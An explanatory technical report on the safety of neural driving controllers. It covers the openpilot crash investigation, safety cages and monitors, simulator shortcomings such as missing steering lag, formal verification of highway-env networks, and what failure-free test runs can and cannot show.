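NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation into openpilot in September 2026. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, describes five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11. The Chinese technology site 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) gives the opening date as 21 September and reports the regulator's preliminary view that openpilot may not adequately detect and respond to stationary or slow vehicles.

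One of the fatal crashes appears to match an accident in Louisiana in February 2026, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the RAV4. The RAV4 was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. comma.ai forbids such developers to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation, under threat of a ban from its servers, but the software can still drive a car after a ban. The news reports do not establish whether FrogPilot's limits differed from the official ones in this crash.

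These reports do not describe the steering or brake commands before the crashes. If the network did not command braking, the limiter had nothing to clip and the command log may look smooth. A limit may also have weakened a hard braking command that came at the last moment. A log of the network's commands before clipping would distinguish these cases.

comma.ai itself warns that vehicles standing in the lane can affect openpilot's cruise control, and that openpilot limits its own deceleration by design. At 3.5 m/s², the example car needs 129 m to stop from 30 m/s, compared with 51 m at the limit of grip. If it started braking 80 m before a parked car, it would hit it at about 18 m/s (66 km/h). Full braking would have stopped it with 29 m to spare. The limit protects the people in the car and behind it from needless hard braking, but it also requires the system to detect a parked vehicle much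 earlier.

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* states that doing nothing is always a safe option in a driver-assistance system. This is true only if the driver notices any obstacle and brakes. The limits give an attentive driver time to correct a wrong movement, but a car that continues smoothly towards a parked vehicle makes no sudden movement to alert the driver.

Other driver-assistance systems have been in similar crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two highway-speed collisions, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle.

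The crash count is weak evidence of how often openpilot fails. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* reports that the device is in more than 30,000 vehicles, but calculating a crash rate would also require the distance they drove with it engaged, and interpreting that rate would require a comparable figure for other cars.

### Safety cages around a learned controller

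A monitor has to compare the network's output with what is on the road to catch a missing brake command. Jerk is a poor trigger for this. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in an online catalogue of risk measures, rates the measure's validity as low for use during driving. Monitors more often use distance and closing speed. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a broader design, a layer that can work with any driving software and considers braking and steering together. NVIDIA says it has proved the layer's guarantees mathematically, but such a proof does not help when the sensors miss an obstacle.

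Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, tested a simple monitor that only prevents collisions with the vehicle ahead. It uses two measures:

time headway = distance / own speed

time to collision = distance / closing speed

Time to collision and headway each cover a weakness of the other. If the example car and the lorry ahead both travel at 30 m/s with a gap of 15 m, the time to collision is infinite because the closing speed is zero, but the headway of 0.5 s would leave the car almost no time to react if the lorry braked. If the car is 30 m behind a lorry that is 15 m/s slower, the headway of 1 s does not reflect how fast the gap is closing, but the time to collision of 2 s does.

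Each measure has risk thresholds, and each threshold requires a minimum amount of braking. The network's output y runs from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle), and the final command is

y = min(network's output, cage's output)

The cage can add braking but cannot prevent the network from braking too hard. If the network outputs 0.3 and the cage outputs −0.6, the car brakes at −0.6. If the network outputs −0.8 instead, the cage's −0.6 has no effect.

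The networks learned by imitating the built-in driver of a simulator, IPG CarMaker, which kept a headway of 2 s. The training data covered two hours of driving on dry roads, during which the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2 m/s². The inputs were headway, closing speed, own speed and own acceleration. One network had three layers of 50 units, and the other had one layer of 10 units. The researchers made the smaller network weak so that the cages would have errors to correct.

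Each test lasted 10 simulated hours, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0. About once an hour, the vehicle ahead braked at 3 to 6 m/s², harder than anything in the training data.

| Controller | Collisions | Commands overridden by the cages | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own driver | 0 | No cages | 1.05 s |
| Larger network with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Small network without cages | 6 | No cages | 0 s |
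| Small network with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Small network after retraining, with cages | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

In the emergencies that Kuutti and colleagues illustrate, the small network began to brake and then accelerated into the vehicle ahead. A limit on command size would not have prevented this, because accelerating is normal when the road is clear. The cages prevented every collision, and their 360 overrides lasted 14.4 s in total, or 0.04% of the drive. They never overrode the larger network, which was already driving well.

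There were few emergencies, and a cage that failed in one dangerous situation out of five would still have about a one in four chance of preventing six collisions in a row. The researchers also tuned the thresholds to avoid collisions with few overrides, so the thresholds may be fitted to this kind of traffic. The car was following another vehicle in every test, so the tests did not cover a parked car coming into view. The cages used the simulator's distances and speeds, so the tests also left out the problem of detecting the obstacle.

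The researchers added the cages' corrections to the training data and trained the small network for another 100,000 steps, after which overrides fell by 45%. This method takes less work than having a human driver label each dangerous situation, but it provides examples only where the cages were active. They tested the retrained network only with the cages in place, so the results do not show whether it could have avoided the collisions on its own.

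### When a better controller makes the monitor less useful

An appealing way to prove a car safe is to measure the controller and the monitor separately. If the controller alone would crash at a certain rate, and the monitor prevents a certain share of those crashes, then

crash rate of the car = crash rate of the controller · (1 − share prevented)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that the share of accidents a safety monitor prevents depends on which mistakes the controller makes. Further training changes those mistakes, so a figure measured with one version of a network may be wrong for the next.

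They tested this in CARLA, the simulator that DriveFuzz also used. They trained a network to drive by reinforcement learning and saved five versions of it along the way. The monitor, which contained no neural network, used a simulated lidar to locate obstacles, estimated their relative speed from two successive scans, and triggered emergency braking if the car was too close to stop.

Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A run ended at a crash or at the destination. The researchers then replayed the same commands with the monitor. They let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because earlier braking would have changed the drive and might have avoided the dangerous situation. Replaying made the comparison fair, but it meant the monitor could not cause a crash, for example by braking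 needlessly in front of another car.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 0.95 | 76% | 0.23 |
| Normal | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.12 |
| Normal | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

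With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. In normal traffic, the increase with the monitor was only about 4%, which could be chance, but crashes increased at all four traffic levels. On average, the fifth version with the monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. An engineer who assumed the monitor worked as well as it had with the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

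For example, suppose the monitor prevents 90% of collisions with vehicles straight ahead but only 20% of collisions from the side.

| | Ahead | From the side | Total without monitor | Total with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 80 | 20 | 100 | 24 |
| After further training | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25 |

The controller alone now has 60% fewer crashes, but the car with its monitor has slightly more. In this example, that can happen only if side collisions become more frequent. If every kind of crash became rarer and the monitor prevented the same share of each kind as before, the car would become safer, even though the overall share prevented might fall. Testing a new version by type of crash is therefore more informative than comparing totals. Terrosi and colleagues do not break down their results by type, so it is unknown which types of crash account for the change.

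The simulated car also drove far worse than any car on the road. Even the fifth version crashed about every 3.4 km in normal traffic without the monitor. All five versions came from a single training run, and the researchers present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitor would have been impractical in a real car because it raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1% of simulation frames. At ten frames a second, that is one frame with a false alarm every 10 to 25 s on average. Some of these alarms may have been useful early warnings, because the researchers counted every alert more than two seconds before a crash as false.

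Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the network. They also ask whether using a monitor's alerts in training, much as Kuutti and colleagues did with their cages, would further reduce the monitor's effectiveness. The network would learn to avoid the situations the monitor can handle, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be ones the monitor misses.

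## What simulation can and cannot show about controller safety

A simulator can put a controller in situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test on a road, such as a lorry braking at full force 20 m ahead. It can also repeat a situation thousands of times and give two controllers identical traffic.

Testing two controllers in identical traffic makes small differences between them easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers A and B each drive 1,000 scenarios, and A crashes in 45 and B in 60. If they drove different scenarios, the gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.13). If they drove the same ones, many of the crashes will coincide. Say both crash in 40 scenarios, A alone in 5 and B alone in 20. If the controllers were equally good, those last 25 crashes would split about evenly, so a split of 5 to 20 is strong evidence that A is better (p ≈ 0.004).

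A controller that outperforms another in a simulator is better in that simulator, at least. But a controller can win by doing things that no real car can do, as the unlimited networks did in PufferDrive.

### What happens to a command in common simulators

According to *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers commonly assume that actuators carry out steering and acceleration commands instantly. Highway-env, a simple open-source simulator for training driving networks, works this way. The documentation by its maintainer, the Farama Foundation, treats the front-wheel angle and the steering command as the same. A comment in the foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* describes a "1st-order response" in the steering, but the code below it sets the wheels to the commanded angle in the same step.

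The highway-env model also ignores tyre grip. At 30 m/s, a 10° steering command gives its car a lateral acceleration of about 32 m/s², more than three times what the example car's tyres can hold. The acceleration would be even higher if the code used a realistic wheelbase instead of the car's full 5 m length.

Other simulators let users choose how realistically the car moves. VISTA, from MIT CSAIL, has a "perfect controller" option that makes the car reach the desired steering angle and speed instantly. In Waymax, Waymo's simulator, users can either set the car's next state directly or send acceleration and steering commands to a kinematic bicycle model without tyre friction. Waymax also flags steps in which the car's motion is kinematically impossible, so engineers can at least count them.

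In nuPlan, the planner outputs a path instead of a steering command. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, explain that this path does not have to be physically possible. A tracking controller follows it as closely as it can by steering and accelerating a kinematic bicycle model. The team requires a controller partly to stop users from cheating with paths no car could drive. But nuPlan also supports "perfect tracking", which moves the car along the planned positions however abruptly they change.

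*Closing the Loop* notes that the tracking controller prevents the simulated car from following a physically infeasible path. This protects the benchmark, but if a plan jumps 1 m sideways within 0.1 s, the car's motion shows only a moderate swerve. "Infeasible" also has a narrow meaning here, because the bicycle model does not limit grip.

Some benchmarks cannot test steering commands directly. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) notes that NAVSIM and similar benchmarks accept only paths, so a network that outputs steering and throttle needs an extra step to convert those commands into a path.

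The network's computing time is another delay that a simulator can leave out. According to its documentation, the nuPlan (2023) planning competition allows a planner up to 1 s of computing for each 0.1 s of simulated driving. A planner that takes 0.9 s to compute a plan still controls the next simulated step, but a real car at 15 m/s would travel 13.5 m before the plan was ready.

Some vehicle models do include the actuator. CommonRoad's software for checking whether a motion is feasible limits both the steering speed and the forward acceleration. TIER IV's *mpc nonlinear*, part of the documentation for Autoware, describes models in which steering and speed follow their commands with a lag:

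rate of change of wheel angle = (commanded angle − wheel angle) / τ

where τ is the time constant. *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* uses the same equation for steering but still lets acceleration change instantly.

CARLA simulates wheels that can spin and tyres that can slide, so it can show failures that a bicycle model cannot. But a detailed simulator can still be wrong, as the steering fault in DriveFuzz's CARLA run shows. Engineers can check any simulator by commanding a steering jump from 0° to 10° and plotting the simulated wheel angle. If the wheels reach 10° in the next step, the simulator has neither a lag nor a realistic rate limit.

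How much these omissions matter depends on the question:

| Question about the controller | What the simulator has to model |
|---|---|
| Can it recover from its own small errors? | The effect of each command on the next input |
| Will passengers feel its twitching? | Steering lag and rate limit |
| Will it weave at high speed? | All delays, including computing time |
| Can it swerve around an obstacle? | Tyre grip and steering rate limit |

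### How a steering lag changes the result

Suppose a controller swings its steering command smoothly from side to side, f times a second. With a first-order lag, the wheels swing less far and trail behind the command:

share of the swing that remains = 1 / √(1 + (2π · f · τ)²)

angle by which the wheels trail = arctan(2π · f · τ)

A full cycle is 360°. The next table applies these formulas to the example car at 10 m/s, with a command that swings 1° to each side five times a second. The steering motor is fast enough to follow this command, so the rate limit has no effect. *DriveZero* used a steering lag of 0.05 s in training, and the simulated tractor on which Oksanen's network first learned had a lag of 0.2 s.

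| Steering lag in the simulator | Share of the swing that remains | Wheels trail by | Peak lateral jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0° | 19.6 m/s³ |
| 0.05 s | 54% | 57.5° (0.03 s) | 10.5 m/s³ |
| 0.2 s | 16% | 81° (0.045 s) | 3.1 m/s³ |

The controller issues the same commands at all three lags, but the jerk is about six times higher with no lag than with a lag of 0.2 s. The car would exceed nuPlan's comfort limit of 8.37 m/s³ with no lag or a lag of 0.05 s, but stay within it with a lag of 0.2 s. If the command jumps between its two extremes every 0.1 s instead of swinging smoothly, more of its amplitude reaches the car, 76% with the 0.05 s lag and 24% with the 0.2 s lag.

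Lag weakens slow steering corrections less than rapid ones, but it still delays them. If the command swings from one side to the other and back in two seconds, the wheels make 99% of the commanded swing with a lag of 0.05 s and 85% with a lag of 0.2 s. With the longer lag, they also respond 0.18 s late, and a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 m in that time. A simulator without lag therefore exaggerates the effect of rapid twitching and underestimates the risk that the car will weave.

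A simulation that models steering lag still needs a rate limit. With a time constant of 0.05 s, wheels commanded to turn 20° would start moving at 400° per second, almost nine times as fast as the example car's steering motor can turn them.

### Similar errors on recordings, opposite results when driving

Even a simple closed-loop simulator can reveal failures that a comparison with recordings misses. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared two models that predicted the steering in recorded drives about equally well. When the models steered in CARLA, one crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most trials. On the recordings, the model that crashed had made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

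In the detailed results, two models had the same mean squared error, 0.0066, in a town that was not in the training data. One completed 1 of its 25 routes (4%), while the other completed 14 (56%).

The correlation of 0.39 between mean squared error and success covers only the half of the team's results with the lowest error. Leaving out the other half narrows the range of errors, which usually weakens a correlation, so the correlation across all the models may be stronger.

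The correlation rose substantially, to 0.77, when Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras pointing 30° to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed from its course, so they test whether the network can steer back. Neither weighting the errors by speed nor adding them up over several steps improved the correlation, although adding them up should expose a constant steering error.

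In the driving tests, the networks controlled only the steering, while CARLA's expert driver controlled the throttle and brake. Codevilla and colleagues expect the weak link between prediction error and driving performance to hold on real roads too, though the exact correlations may differ.

### From simulation to real vehicles

Evidence from robotics suggests that an unmodelled delay can ruin a controller. Oksanen cites a 2018 study in which Peng and colleagues trained a controller in simulation and transferred it to a real robot. They randomly varied the simulated robot's properties during training so that the controller would not depend on one exact set of values. The success rate was 89% when they included latency among these properties and 29% when they did not. The robot's task differs from driving, so the drop may not be the same size for cars.

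Another approach is to measure the real actuator and use the measurements in the simulator. Oksanen did this with the tractor's dead time and lag, rounding each by 0.02 s to fit the simulation's time steps. The simulation also limited steering to 26.5° per second, faster than the network can command. On the real tractor, the rewritten networks followed the path with errors of the same order as those of pure pursuit, a standard method that steers towards a point further along the path. The simulated tractor moved at only 1 m/s, where tyre grip hardly matters.

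Even a carefully matched simulation can differ from the real vehicle. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) tested a small vehicle with car-like steering in simulation and in reality. The simulation included the vehicle's 0.16 s steering lag, but the simulated vehicle held the commanded speed exactly, while the real one exceeded it. The study therefore did not compare the absolute results of the two.

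The real vehicle also received its position late, usually by 8 to 17 ms. At its speed of 0.40 to 0.67 m/s, this shifted the position by only 3 to 12 mm, while tracking errors were 34 to 144 mm. At 30 m/s, a 17 ms delay would shift it by half a metre, so leaving the delay out of a simulation can matter a great deal at motorway speed even if it is harmless in a slow test.

The vehicle adds a further delay because it takes time to start turning after the wheels move. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with a Clothoid-Based Lateral Controller* (2026) compared the bicycle model with TruckSim, a detailed truck simulator, at about 30 km/h. In TruckSim, the truck's path curved later than the bicycle model predicted. The researchers reproduced the difference with a second-order lag, which responds more gradually than a first-order lag, and designed a filter to compensate for it. Since TruckSim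 is also a simulator, the comparison shows what the bicycle model leaves out but not how accurate TruckSim is.

Smoothness scores can change outside the simulator too, as they did with the CAPS drone controllers. The rally-road correlations are valuable partly because they come from a real car.

### Combining two simulators

Because a single simulator may be wrong, engineers can test the controller in a second one. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) calls such a pair "digital siblings". It cites an earlier study that ran the same pedestrian-detection tests in two commercial simulators and found different safety violations in each.

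Biagiola and colleagues tested three lane-keeping networks, including DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, in the simulators Udacity and BeamNG. Their method has four steps:

1. They train or adjust each network so that it can drive in both simulators.
2. For each simulator, a search program generates roads that test the network in many different ways.
3. They run the roads generated for one simulator in the other as well.
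4. They group similar roads and predict a failure where the two simulators agree that the car leaves its lane.

The combined prediction of two general simulators matched the failures in a third simulation better than either simulator's prediction did alone. The third was a digital twin, a software replica of a particular vehicle, here a 1:16-scale electric car. The experiment shows that the two simulators can predict the results of a more specific one, but it does not test whether they can predict failures of a full-size car on a road.

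Requiring two simulators to agree also means missing more real failures. Suppose each simulator detects 80% of real failures and wrongly predicts a failure on 10% of safe roads. If their mistakes are independent, both will raise a false alarm on only 1% of safe roads, but they will agree on only 64% of real failures. For a safety test, it may be better to investigate every failure that either simulator finds.

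Simulators often share simplifications, so their errors may not be independent. If two simulators both leave out steering lag, a controller can be stable in both and still make the real car weave.

### A proof of safety and a simulator that did not match it

A mathematical proof can cover every situation that a model allows, including those that no simulation run reaches. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives such a proof for a car on a single straight lane. The task came from a research challenge that supplied a written specification and networks trained in highway-env.

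In their model, the car ahead may accelerate or brake as hard as it likes at any moment. The controlled car chooses a new acceleration at least every T seconds. It cannot always brake at full strength, but it can count on a certain minimum. It stays safe if it could still stop behind the other car when both brake:

x₁ + v₁² / (2 · b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂² / (2 · b₂)

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the controlled car, x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead, and L is the length of a car. b₁ is the minimum braking deceleration guaranteed for the controlled car, and b₂ is the maximum possible for the car ahead. If the controlled car does not brake now, it must also allow for the distance it will travel before it can next react.

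Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to show that a controller that respects this condition never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. They proved a similar result for a faster car approaching from behind.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the car ahead can brake at 8.8 m/s² and the controlled car is holding its speed:

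| Weakest braking of the controlled car | Longest time between decisions | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 m/s² | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| 6 m/s² | 0.1 s | 27 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.1 s | 42 m |
| 6 m/s² | 1 s | 54 m |

If engineers assume braking of 6 m/s² and worn brakes deliver only 5, the proof no longer applies and the gap is 15 m too short. The model also uses exact positions and speeds, and its acceleration changes the instant the controller issues a command. Real brakes need time to build up pressure, so the gap would have to be larger.

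The researchers then tried to connect the proof to the networks and found that highway-env did not follow the specification:

| | Specification | highway-env as supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Brake" command | The car slows down | A target speed drops by 5 m/s, and the car may speed up to reach it |
| Braking strength | May be weaker than the maximum | Always the maximum |
| Car ahead | May brake fully at any time | Very rarely brakes hard |
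| Speed | Between zero and a fixed limit | Occasionally outside this range |

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its target speed is 20 m/s, a "brake" command lowers the target to 15 m/s, but the car still accelerates. A log of such commands would be misleading evidence about braking.

Prebet and colleagues therefore changed the settings so that the network commanded acceleration directly, and trained a new network. According to slides from their conference talk, the new network drove 1,000 simulations in the standard traffic without a crash. A verification program then searched for every situation in which the network's choice would break the safety condition. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of such situations. Simulations in the standard traffic that started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking could have prevented.

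The researchers also ran 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead made an emergency stop and the controlled car had only its minimum braking. With the network alone, the car crashed in 996 of them. It never crashed when a monitor replaced unsafe commands or when a shield limited the network to safe ones. In the standard traffic, the monitor reduced the average reward from 17.63 to 16.72, while the shield left it unchanged.

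A second network was trained alongside cars that often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with a braking car ahead, yet verification again found thousands of situations that led to a crash. Training on dangerous cases helped in randomly generated simulations but did not make the network safe in every situation.

Some of these crashes occurred even when the car braked as hard as it could, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time step caused them. In each step, highway-env moves the car at the speed it had when the step began, so a braking car travels slightly too far. When the car brakes from speed v to a stop with a time step of Δt, the total error is v · Δt / 2. From 30 m/s, that is 1.5 m with steps of 0.1 s and 0.15 m with steps of 0.01 s. Smaller steps eliminated these false crashes, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own commands remained.

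Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current version of highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. Where the simulator and the written specification differed, they treated the specification as correct, but they acknowledge that in other projects the simulator may be right and the specification wrong.

### What 10,000 runs without a failure show

Test results without a failure still leave room for a substantial failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper bound at 95% confidence:

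p ≈ 3 / n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 runs. If each run lasts 15 s, as in nuPlan's competition, the test covers about 42 hours of driving and is still compatible with one failure every 14 hours. To show that failures occur less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would need 30,000 hours without a failure, or 7.2 million such runs.

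The runs also have to be independent. If 10,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and a repetition always gives the same result, they count as only 100 runs and the bound is about 3%.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations that the simulator generates. Prebet and colleagues' first network completed 1,000 runs in the standard traffic without a crash, which puts its crash rate there below about 0.3%. With a braking car ahead, its crash rate was 99.6%. The 538 crashes found through verification are consistent with the 0.3% bound, because the search deliberately chose starting positions that the simulator rarely or never generates.

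Larger benchmarks also have gaps in their traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities but left out heavy rain and night. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping distance from the car ahead. Prebet and colleagues blame the same model for the lack of hard braking in highway-env. Pedestrians in nuPlan always repeat their recorded movements, so they never step back from a car that drives differently from the recorded one.

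Searching for failures, as DriveFuzz does, finds weaknesses more efficiently than running random traffic. But the search favours dangerous situations, so the number of failures it finds does not show how often the controller would fail on real roads. To estimate that rate, engineers would also need to know how often those situations occur there.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

UN and EU approval rules accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that the simulation is credible. The EU's regulation on automated driving systems, 2022/1426, lists five properties to assess:

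- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces real data
- correctness of its data and algorithms
- usability, including the training and experience that its users need
- fitness for the purpose

UN Regulation No 171 takes a similar approach for driver assistance.

How accurate a simulator appears for a steering controller depends on which quantities engineers compare. Rapid steering swings barely move a car sideways, so the simulated and real paths could agree almost perfectly even if the simulator left out the steering lag. To detect the missing lag, engineers would have to send the same commands to the car and the simulator and compare the wheel angle and lateral acceleration.
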